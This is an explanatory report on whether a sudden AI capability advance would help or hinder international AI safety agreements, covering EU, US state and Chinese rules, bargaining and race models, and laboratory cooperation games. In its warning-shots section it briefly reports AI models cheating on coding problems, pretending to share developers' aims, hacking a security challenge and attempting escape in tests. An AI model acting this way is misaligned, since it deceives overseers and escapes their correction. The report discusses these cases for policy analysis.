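# International agreements on AI safety standards: whether a sudden advance in AI makes them easier, and the precedents

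## What a shared AI safety standard would be, and why its timing is debated

An AI safety standard is a requirement for AI developers or models, such as testing before release or reporting incidents. An international agreement on safety standards would commit several governments to impose the same requirements, as many already do for aircraft, ships and nuclear plants. Proposals usually apply such standards to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

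*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects the usual reasons for having international rules as well as national ones. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance probably requires cooperation between countries. The harms would also cross borders, and governments that compete without an agreement may neglect safety.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Some people expect agreement to become easier after a capability jump, meaning an advance in what AI can do that is much larger than most people expected, because it would make the technology's power plain to the public and to leaders. Others expect the same jump to speed up a race. If the first group is right, it makes sense to draft a text now so that it is ready when leaders want one. If the second group is right, governments should agree before the jump, because they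 will be less willing to afterwards.

### Four standards that governments could share

Many proposals rest on testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. The developer or an outside examiner tries to find out whether a model can, for example, help a novice build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of experts in which between 62% and 87%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before deployment would reduce the risk, and 98% thought such audits technically feasible. But the UK's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, thinks the tests are informative mainly when a model fails them, because a model that cannot answer hard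 questions about biology is probably of little use to an attacker, but one that can answer them may be of little use too.

Protection of model weights is a security requirement. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. Anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its safeguards by training it further. Incident reporting requires a developer to tell an authority when something has gone wrong. It drew still wider support in the same survey, from 70% to 91%. A halting condition specifies in advance a finding that would require a developer to stop training a model or keep it off the market. This is the most demanding requirement for a company, since it may lose its product. Scholefield and colleagues include such a condition in their own treaty proposal, under which an international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause above a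 set level of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training takes).

### How far existing rules already overlap

The EU AI Act and laws in California and New York cover much of this ground. All three use training compute as a trigger. The EU threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the 10²⁶ set by the two states. The state laws also reserve many duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

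The EU AI Act's *Article 55* sets out its duties in four short clauses. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the detail. A company may sign the code to help show that it complies; one that doesn't sign must satisfy the European Commission by other means. The American texts are the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

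| Standard | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Developer must evaluate the model; Code signatories also report to the Commission's AI Office, normally by release | Large developer must publish summaries of its own risk assessments by release | As in California |
| Protection of weights | "Adequate" cybersecurity; the Code names attackers to defend against | Large developer must publish, and follow, its own security practices | As in California |
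| Incident reports | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk |
| Halting | Code signatories proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable | Whatever the developer's own framework contains | As in California |

The texts overlap more in the subjects they cover than in what they require. If intruders copy a frontier model's weights but have so far hurt nobody, the EU AI Act's Code of Practice gives the developer five days to report the breach. In California and New York, the developer need not report it, because the theft becomes a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The Code also has gaps. It defines an outside attacker as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend, which is far less than an intelligence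 service could muster. Developers must always plan for insiders as well, but they must plan for other attackers, such as a foreign state, only where they expect one. Once a model's weights are public anywhere in the world, the duty also lapses for every weaker model.

The texts differ more on when a developer must stop developing a model. A signatory of the Code may continue only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria it writes itself. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It has held these powers, along with the power to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover, since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. California's SB 53 sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop, but it requires large developers to comply with the safety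 frameworks they publish, including any halting conditions they choose to put in them.

New York nearly adopted something stricter. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* said the RAISE Act of 2025 forbade developers to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The transparency and reporting duties in the 2026 text include no such ban. A New York State Senate bill of May 2026 would restore some substantive requirements by having the state set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028.

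China's nearest equivalent is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, led work on the first version, published in September 2024, and on a second a year later. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first as a governance "toolbox" rather than hard law. The second gives technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see in the second version a growing concern about abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. Californian legislators would recognise these concerns, but the duties imposed in China are less similar to California's. The Chinese regulations that the World Internet Conference's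 *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites on this subject deal with generative AI services and the labelling of synthetic content.

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes, is more optimistic. It finds the major powers, including China, converging on testing before release and fast incident reporting. It somewhat overstates the case on incident reporting, because it lists theft of model weights among the incidents that companies must report in California but omits the condition that someone has to get hurt. Its example of American federal policy is voluntary. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days of access before release.

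### The forms an agreement can take

Governments can get from similar rules to a shared one by several routes, which bind them to very different degrees.

A binding treaty creates duties under international law for every state that ratifies it. For a safety standard, each state would normally have to pass and enforce a domestic law that imposes the requirement on its own developers, and accept whatever inspection the treaty provides for. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general obligations first and leaves the specifics to later protocols, as the UN climate convention does. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights is of this type, and Scholefield and colleagues call it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. A political declaration, the usual product of the AI summits, creates no legal duty, so a government that ignores one risks little more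 than embarrassment.

"Standard" can also mean a technical standard, which is a document issued by a standards body. For AI, the main such body is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. A technical standard does not bind a state until a law refers to it. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows a European harmonised standard is legally presumed to have met the duties that the standard covers. California and New York require large developers to publish how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks. One well-written test protocol could therefore enter three legal systems without a treaty, though in California and New York companies would only have to address it.

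Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's safety certificate instead of doing its own inspection. It agrees not to repeat the tests, which it will do only if it trusts the other country's examiners. Scholefield and colleagues think an AI agreement would probably need mutual recognition, because the most thorough tests require deep access to a model and security clearance, and a national institute may be able to run them only on models from its own jurisdiction. New York's law includes a limited domestic version, under which the state may let a developer satisfy the incident-reporting duty by meeting an equivalent federal rule.

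A bilateral channel commits two governments to talk to or warn each other, and usually leaves their domestic rules unchanged. According to GCSP, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Based on that description, the protocol could be little more than a bilateral channel.

The claim that a sudden advance in AI will bring agreement combines several predictions. Governments could issue a declaration within weeks, for example, and still have no treaty years later.

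### Accidents, discoveries and capability jumps

People use "warning shot" for any event that makes a future extreme risk vivid without itself being a global catastrophe. The term covers quite different events, including accidents, scientific discoveries and capability jumps. After an accident, there are victims, investigators can look for a cause, and the natural response is a rule against that cause. A scientific discovery, such as that of the thinning ozone layer, reveals a hazard that already existed, and owning the hazard gives nobody an advantage. In a capability jump, somebody has built something that others do not have, which makes it both frightening and attractive.

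An AI model could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software without anyone using it in an attack. No accident would have occurred. The event would be partly a discovery, since the flaws were already there, and programmers could fix them without a treaty. It would also be a capability jump, because the model would protect whoever held it and could threaten everyone else, and no one could be sure how soon a rival would have its equal. A leader could reasonably conclude either that such models need common controls or that the country needs its own quickly.

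Existing rules handle this case unevenly. The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident as one involving injury, catastrophic harm that has occurred, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that raises catastrophic risk, and New York uses the same definition. Finding flaws meets none of these conditions. A state would learn of the capability from the developer's published summaries and its confidential reports on internal use, if the developer's own assessment detected it. The EU AI Act's Code of Practice defines a "near miss" as a serious incident that could have happened but did not, which fits the flaw-finding model awkwardly because no incident was under way. However, the Code also covers the case by requiring signatories to revise their risk report to the AI Office when a model's capabilities have changed materially. An international standard that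 covered only incident reports would miss the kind of event that some people expect to prompt the standard.

### The hopeful chain and its rival

Spelled out, the hopeful expectation has six links:

1. A capability jump occurs.
2. Attention to AI rises, among the public and among officials.
3. Leaders see a danger that they share with rival states, and not only a danger from those states.
4. A usable proposal exists, specific enough to sign.
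5. The rivals accept it.
6. The agreement outlasts the attention that produced it.

Something like the first two steps has happened at least once. Scholefield and colleagues say the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 led to an unprecedented wave of policy responses. They also report that many researchers complain the resulting measures are mostly voluntary or broadly worded, which suggests problems with the later steps.

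A sequence this long is much less likely than any single step in it. To use invented numbers, if each of the five steps after the jump had an 80% chance of following from the steps before it, the whole sequence would happen about one time in three. At 60%, it would happen about one time in thirteen. A low total would not refute the claim, which is only that a jump makes agreement easier than it would otherwise be. If a jump raised the chance of a binding agreement from 2% to 8%, it would have made agreement easier, though still unlikely.

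People who expect the opposite accept the first two links, that a jump occurs and attention rises. But they think leaders would mainly notice how much there is to win, and assume that their rivals had noticed too. The leading state would have a new reason not to slow down, and the state behind it would have a reason to spend more and refuse any limit that would keep it in second place. Both would start to see safety rules as a handicap, and each would try to deny the other chips, models and expertise, which would erode the trust an agreement needs. The World Internet Conference, whose working group was largely Chinese, makes roughly this complaint about current policy, blaming export controls and zero-sum thinking for the shrinking room for cooperation. That is the account of one party to the dispute, but the mechanism doesn't depend on who is at fault.

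The two views differ on the third link, and each could be right about different issues. The United States and China might agree to keep advanced models from terrorists, who would endanger both countries, while competing on everything else. Evidence that a jump caused alarm therefore does very little to show which view is right. Better evidence would be a government accepting, after a jump, a limit on its own developers that it had refused before.

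## Theory: how a sudden advance could help or hinder agreement

Political scientists have studied how sudden events lead to new laws and, mostly in separate work, how rival states cooperate. The work on new laws helps predict whether a jump in AI capabilities would draw attention to a shared safety standard and whether a proposal would be ready in time. The work on cooperation addresses whether rival governments would then accept the proposal and keep to it. It gives more grounds for doubt, because a jump would almost certainly attract attention but could either strengthen or weaken rivals' incentives to cooperate.

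### How attention turns into policy

The best-known account of timing is John Kingdon's book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should address. In the policy stream, specialists draft and debate proposals, often for years before anyone in power is interested. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and shifts in the public mood. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide, so that someone can join them.

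A capability jump mainly affects the problem stream, and perhaps the public mood, but it doesn't produce a treaty proposal. Kingdon's theory therefore implies that governments will adopt a proposal that was already in circulation, or very little. According to a summary by the Commons Library, a resource site for campaigners, the window closes when the crisis passes, when a key official leaves, when people think the problem is fixed, or when no single alternative emerges. AI standards could easily fail for the last reason, because the EU's code and the laws of California and New York treat the same theft of model weights so differently.

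Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden events that draw public and official attention to a problem at the same time. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most such events change which issues dominate debate in their field. They can also mobilise interest groups, who often try to expand the issue or contain it. An earlier book by Birkland contrasts two American accidents. Public outrage at the visible damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, which had less tangible effects and occurred in a field where politics was already highly polarised, produced fewer concrete results.

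By that comparison, a capability jump looks like a rather weak focusing event. An AI model that finds flaws in software leaves no visible damage, and the companies that expect to profit from it are already organised. On the other hand, millions of people can try a new model themselves. Birkland's cases all involved harm, so they are poor evidence about events that mostly impress people.

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes how public attention to a problem rises and fades in a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". In the first stage, the problem alarms some experts, but the public takes little notice. In the second, a dramatic series of events alarms the public, who are also very confident that the government can do something effective fairly soon. In the third, people gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit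 many of them. In the fourth, they become discouraged, frightened or bored and lose interest, and by then another issue has usually entered the second stage. In the fifth, the issue receives less attention for a long period, with occasional revivals.

The third stage is the awkward one for a safety standard, because governments would be discovering how much a halting condition could cost their own companies at about the time negotiators had to settle its wording. But Downs also observed that institutions founded at the height of concern almost always outlast it, and that an issue that has been through the cycle keeps a higher average level of attention than one that has not. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a test of the theory, found that organisational activity peaks during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern. If so, a government that wants a sudden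 advance to lead to something lasting should probably use the first months to set up a body that can go on negotiating, such as a permanent forum of testing institutes, and not expect a finished treaty.

AI may not follow the cycle exactly. Downs thought an issue was likely to go through it if most people did not suffer from the problem, if the arrangements causing the problem benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if the issue was not, or was no longer, exciting in itself. AI does have powerful beneficiaries. But a catastrophe would not harm only a minority, and AI keeps producing new events, so attention could return with each release.

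All these theories grew mainly out of domestic politics, and Downs explicitly limited his to American domestic issues. An international agreement needs favourable politics in several countries at once. To use invented numbers, if each of two governments is receptive in one year out of five, and their receptive years are unrelated, both will be receptive in the same year only one year in twenty-five. A capability jump that the whole world notices could make both receptive in the same year. This is a good reason to think a jump could help, and purely domestic theories leave it out. Even so, two governments that are both paying attention may want very different things.

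### Agreeing on terms and enforcing them

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that almost every issue in international cooperation involves two problems, one after the other. Governments first have to choose one agreement from many that they would all prefer to none, and then they have to keep one another from breaking it. Earlier scholars had sorted issues by which problem they seemed to present, such as choosing a common arrangement for radio standards or preventing cheating in arms control. An AI standard fits Fearon's description well. States would have to agree on a threshold, tests and inspectors, and afterwards each could gain by training a forbidden model in secret.

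Something has to make a deal worth having before governments will bargain over it. Fearon's examples are new scientific knowledge, which revealed benefits from cooperating before the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and satellites, which made it possible to monitor arms treaties. A sudden advance in AI could do the same if two governments learned from it that they faced a common danger. But it would also change the value of what they were bargaining over.

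Fearon models bargaining as a war of attrition. Two states both want an agreement but prefer different ones, and each holds out in the hope that the other will give way. Let a deal be worth z to one state, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 1 − z to the other. The two deals available are x, which the first state prefers, and y. Without an agreement the states lose c₁ and c₂ a year, and they discount the future at a yearly rate r. If neither gives way at once, the expected delay in years is:

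(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

In an invented example with a discount rate of 10%, yearly losses of 5 each and a difference of 0.5 between the deals, the expected delay is just under six months. If the difference grows to 1 because the terms now decide who leads in a much more valuable technology, the delay rises to a year. If the yearly losses then double too, it falls back to six months. So a jump in AI that raises the stakes delays agreement unless the losses from going without one rise in proportion.

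A longer view makes this worse. States that care a lot about later years find it easier to enforce a deal, since they would lose years of cooperation by cheating, but they also have more reason to hold out for good terms. If leaders thought that whoever was ahead in AI after the jump would stay ahead for decades, they would bargain harder over each clause. The formula describes only equilibria with some delay, and Fearon's model also allows quicker agreement in such cases.

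Enforcement depends on how quickly one state can detect and answer cheating by the other. In Fearon's model, a state will keep to a deal worth z to it if the delay before detection is no longer than:

(1/r) × ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

Here a is the yearly gain from cheating and c is the yearly loss once cooperation has broken down. With an even split, a discount rate of 10% and c = 1, a gain of 10 from cheating permits a detection delay of about eighteen months. If the gain doubles to 20, the other side has to notice within about nine months. So even if neither side becomes less honest, an inspection system that was good enough before a capability jump could be inadequate after it.

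Fearon thinks that when governments expect a deal to be unenforceable, they will discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague for other political purposes, or not bargain at all. A quick declaration after a sudden advance, with no means of checking compliance, would therefore be hard to interpret. One would expect it from governments that have seen a common danger and started work on it, but also from governments that have given up on enforcement and want publicity.

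Bargaining goes faster if one solution stands out. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) called such a solution a focal point. Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. The station was no better than other meeting places, but each person could expect the other to think of it. Fearon notes that focal points might speed up agreement between states, and cites an argument that ideas about policy can make one agreement stand out.

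Training compute supplies some possible limits, although the EU and the American states have already picked different thresholds, and both are round numbers. A sudden advance could supply a better limit, because everybody would have heard of the same model. "Nothing more capable than this" and "no new training runs" are both easy to understand. However, the first would let the lagging state catch up, whereas the second would keep it behind, so the negotiators would be back in the war of attrition, this time over which limit to adopt.

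A sudden advance also makes promises less believable. The political scientist Tingley explains that a state that expects to become stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength against the other side. The state that expects to lose ground then has a reason to choose conflict now, and this reason is stronger the more it values the future. If a new model shows that one country's lead will soon bring military or economic dominance, the other country may distrust even a generous offer. A proposal would have to limit what the leading country could do later, at a time when that country is least inclined to accept such limits.

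### A worked example: adhere or race

A simple game illustrates when a sudden advance would help agreement, though its numbers are invented. Two states each choose to adhere to a safety standard or to race. If one races alone, it gains g and the other loses s. If both race, neither gets ahead, so these gains and losses cancel out. Each state that races also adds p to the perceived probability of a catastrophe in which both states would lose L.

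If a state's rival adheres, the state gets 0 by adhering too and g − pL by racing, so it does better by racing if g exceeds pL. If the rival races, the state faces the danger from the rival's racing whatever it does. Adhering also means losing s by falling behind. Racing avoids that loss but adds another pL of danger, so the state does better by racing if s exceeds pL.

Let g = 4, s = 6 and L = 100. The table gives one state's payoff in each situation, and both states get 0 if both adhere.

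| Perceived danger and prize | Race while the other adheres | Adhere while the other races | Both race | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1% | 3 | −7 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| p = 5% | −1 | −11 | −10 | Assurance game |
| p = 8% | −4 | −14 | −16 | Adhering is always best |
| p = 5%, g and s doubled | 3 | −17 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |

At 1%, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round neither state has a reason to keep a promise to adhere. At 5%, the states are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to adhere if and only if it expects the other to do so. Mutual adherence and mutual racing are both stable. At 8%, a state should adhere even if its rival races, because the danger added by joining the race outweighs the disadvantage of falling behind.

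In the assurance game, the outcome can depend on how confident each state is that the other will adhere. If a state thinks its rival will adhere with probability q, it should adhere when pL is at least qg + (1 − q)s. At p = 5%, it must be at least 50% sure that its rival will adhere. The threshold rises to 75% at p = 4.5% and falls to 25% at p = 5.5%. Inspections and reliable communication could give states the confidence they need. They could also help in the prisoner's dilemma if the states play it repeatedly and can punish cheating, as in Fearon's model, but then the states need a credible threat as well as good information.

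If a capability jump doubles the prize, so that g = 8 and s = 12, but the perceived danger stays at 5%, the dilemma returns. A state that would previously have adhered alongside its rival now prefers to race if the rival adheres. The perceived danger, p, would have to rise above 8% to restore the assurance game, and above 12% for adhering to be best whatever the rival does. A jump therefore helps only if it raises the perceived danger enough relative to the perceived prize. Even a frightening demonstration can make agreement harder if it raises the perceived prize more than the perceived danger.

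The two governments also need to see the danger similarly. Suppose the prize is the original one, and one state puts the danger at 5% while the other puts it at 1%. The less worried state races whatever its rival does. The more worried state expects this, so it races too. If the more worried state put the danger at 8%, it would adhere alone, and its rival would take the gain. Scientific exchanges that brought the two estimates closer could help more than a further scare that alarmed only one government.

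The assumption that each racer adds the same amount of danger is important. If one racer creates the whole danger and a second adds none, a state whose rival is already racing cannot reduce the danger by holding back, so it always races. The danger is still a reason not to race first, but no amount of fear can make adhering the best choice whatever the rival does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a related result in a model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. In that model, the common catastrophe cancels out of the comparison that determines when each side acts. The paper also argues that states will abandon safety measures if they regard coming second as infinitely bad, which corresponds to an infinite s in the example.

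People can accept a very large risk without believing in an infinite loss. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the example above where the prize doubles, a state whose rival is racing would tolerate an additional risk of almost 12%.

Racing could also raise p itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster development leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, and that competition draws people and AI labour away from that research. This would give governments a reason for restraint, but only if their leaders recognise that racing affects the risk. If they treat the risk as fixed, they would underestimate the danger of racing.

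### Models of the race

Researchers have also modelled competitors who choose how much safety to give up. In an early and influential model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A disaster leaves every team with nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus its "enmity", a measure of how much it minds that another team won.

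Surprisingly, information can increase the danger. To see why, suppose two teams have complete enmity, meaning that each regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster, and that their capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each weighs a safer victory against a lower chance of winning, and both choose a safety level of 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50%.

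If instead the teams know both capabilities, the team that is behind knows exactly how much safety it would have to give up to win. With complete enmity, it will give up all its safety if that is enough to win. To stay ahead, the leader must then limit its own safety to the size of its lead. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so the leader's safety averages a third and the chance of disaster rises to about 67%. The danger in *Racing to the precipice* can also grow with more teams or more enmity, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, calls the process a race to the bottom on safety.

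A public capability jump is partly information of this kind. If it reveals that two countries are nearly level, the model predicts less safety. If it reveals a lead of 0.8, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8, and the danger is fairly low. The fear that a jump would speed up the race is therefore better founded when the jump shows a close contest. A commanding lead might make the leader more careful without any agreement, but it would probably also greatly alarm the rival.

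Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out several things that diplomacy depends on. The teams compete only once, so they cannot punish one another later, and they cannot negotiate. They also know exactly how risky their choices are, so no event can lead them to raise their estimate of the risk. The model explains well why competitors cut safety, but it is of little use for working out how they might stop.

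The race also depends on who suffers from an accident. *To regulate or not* (2019) models developers who need many rounds of work to reach supremacy in some field. Safe developers bear a cost and move more slowly, while unsafe ones move faster but risk a setback that falls on them alone. This assumption about setbacks seems reasonable for a company whose careless product fails, since its competitors would survive and might benefit. It fits a catastrophe that crosses borders much less well. A sudden advance that persuades leaders they face that kind of danger changes what they have to negotiate about.

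*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose a speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while the threshold for safe capability rises as safety research advances. If the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that are level cannot sustain joint pacing permanently. The racing equilibrium can remain even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

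In that paper, two equally capable firms both pause if they are only moderately above the safe threshold, but race if they are far above it. A big jump could therefore carry both firms past the range in which they would have paused. States may behave differently from firms, but this is a reason not to assume that a bigger shock always produces more restraint.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reports that hidden capabilities also make pacing harder to sustain in a game of the same structure by Fudenberg and Koh. Information has a different use in this game than in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which explains their apparently opposite findings. In the one-time race, knowing a rival's position helps a team decide when to gamble. When competitors interact over time, each must be able to see whether the other is still holding back. A government that wants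 pacing should probably prefer visibility once an agreement exists, but has less reason to want it before then.

Labs race because each wants to win commercial leadership and because each bears only part of the danger it adds. Gan tries to measure how much of the racing comes from the first reason. The model covers a "takeoff" period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months. A common rule on how much computing power they devote to research would lengthen it to 69 months.

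Removing the contest for leadership first closes more than 90% of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between racing and the common rule if that probability is 75% at full speed, and 69% of the gap if it is 25%. These shares depend on the order of removal. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the first case and 44% in the second. Gan also took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The figures therefore show what such a race would imply, but they can't establish that real labs respond this strongly to the prize.

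Still, the model suggests that a standard should cover pace as well as safety work. Requiring every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, while the common rule on pace cuts it to about 4%. When only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way. A capability jump could make governments willing to require more safety work but not to limit speed, because the jump would also make speed more valuable.

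Publishing every finding immediately also slows the labs in Gan's model, since no lab can get ahead. This gives every lab its rivals' capabilities, rather than only information about how strong those rivals are. For states, sharing that much would be a major concession. Gan also notes that in practice labs publish late and keep some research private, and that what they do publish reaches foreign competitors.

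### Should anyone wait for a warning shot?

Some people who want strict AI rules expect that a warning shot will eventually make them politically possible. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against relying on one, mainly because many warnings have already passed with little effect. Anthropic's Claude models have cheated on coding problems and pretended to share their developers' aims, and an OpenAI model has hacked its way through a security challenge. People once argued that the world would take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape, but most people were unconcerned when these things happened in tests.

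This is partly because people interpret events through what they already believe. If an AI tries to escape and fails, someone who expects loss of control will see an early attempt, while someone who doesn't will see a malfunction that the developer can patch. According to a student paper by Mowl, Kingdon found that personal experience and powerful symbols tended to reinforce policymakers' existing perceptions and were not major influences on the agenda by themselves. This evidence is second-hand and concerns American domestic policy, but it agrees with Birkland's account of interest groups competing to define what an event means.

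*Will there be warning shots?* argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would not make a clumsy first attempt that gave humanity time to respond. Any earlier disaster would come from a weaker system, and companies could interpret it to suit themselves. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

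Some people dispute the premise. Developers release models in quick succession, and the models are very good at some things and poor at others, so one of them might well attempt something dangerous and fail. The argument is also weaker against capability jumps than against accidents, because a jump can show people what is coming without anything going wrong.

Even a clear disaster may not lead to the obvious rule. The supplement gives the example of COVID-19, after which governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak. A disaster can also prompt action against a target largely unrelated to it. In the supplement's example, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because some officials already wanted to do so and the attacks gave them an opportunity.

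The Iraq example supports the usual reply to the sceptics, that preparation can make even a modest event useful. If officials in several governments already have a text, and the public has already heard why a certain kind of event would matter, people can understand its importance without a catastrophe. Congress had been arguing about oil spills for fourteen years before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, so legislators weren't starting from nothing. Studies of earlier disasters likewise tend to list a ready solution among several conditions for international agreement. *Will there be warning shots?* also recommends preparing, and the practical disagreement is mostly about whether to wait for an event before asking for limits. Waiting makes sense only if governments would refuse now and would still have time to act later.

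However, officials who favour racing can prepare too. A government that has a plan for a safety standard may also have plans for more chips, tighter export controls and a national AI project. After a sudden advance, the officials who favour racing would have an advantage because their plan, unlike an international standard, does not need a rival's consent. Experiments on cooperation can test some of these reactions to an advance.

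This is a reason to agree on some duties before a sudden advance, and to have them take effect when a model reaches a specified capability. Governments that don't yet know who will lead may accept limits that a clear leader would refuse, much as teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose more safety when they know less. But the leader could try to renegotiate as soon as it knew it was ahead.

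A prepared text could help mainly by raising each state's confidence that the other will adhere. As a rough illustration, in the worked example with a perceived danger of 5% and the original prize, raising that confidence from 40% to 60% would be enough to make a state adhere rather than race. If the prize doubled, even complete confidence would not be enough, because a state would still gain more by racing against one that was certain to adhere. The text would then have to reduce the gain from racing, through penalties or a share of the benefits for states that hold back.

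## Laboratory games, crisis exercises and opinion surveys

To study how people respond to a shared danger, experimental economists have had groups play games for real money. In a threshold game, every member of a group loses money unless the group pays enough to prevent a "catastrophe". The games described here were designed with climate change in mind, but they are relevant to the effects of a jump in AI capability because an experimenter can make the danger more likely, or show more clearly where it begins, without changing anything else.

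### Paying to prevent a shared loss

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2008. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the experiment and explains the rules. Six players start with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds a player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps their remaining money. If it falls short, they lose that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version.

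A fair share is €20, so a player who pays it in a successful group goes home with €20. If nobody pays anything, each player goes home with an average of €4 when the chance of loss is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. The group clearly gains by paying only when the chance is 90%. Most groups missed the target, and even at 90% only about half reached it, although everyone understood the danger and the group could afford to prevent it.

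In Milinski's game, the players knew how much they had to pay. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) made players progressively less certain of that amount. In a 2012 paper, they had found that people cooperated just as well when they were unsure how large the loss would be, but that cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold lay.

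For the 2014 paper, 500 students in Magdeburg played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each of five versions. Each student had €11 to spend and another €20 in reserve. A player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's purchases fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version, or 15 per player, which would cost each player €6. Players first announced a non-binding target for the group and a non-binding pledge of their own, then decided once how many chips to buy.

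| Threshold, in chips | Groups that removed all danger | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second version, the six groups that did not eliminate the risk still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. When the range was only ten chips wider, no group avoided it.

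The payoffs explain why cooperation breaks down there. An extra chip at the higher price costs the buyer €1 and returns €0.05, a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of R chips, the extra chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the buyer. The chip is therefore worth buying only if R is below about 15.8. The players are in an assurance game when R is below that limit, but a larger R puts them in a prisoner's dilemma because each gains by leaving the last chips to somebody else.

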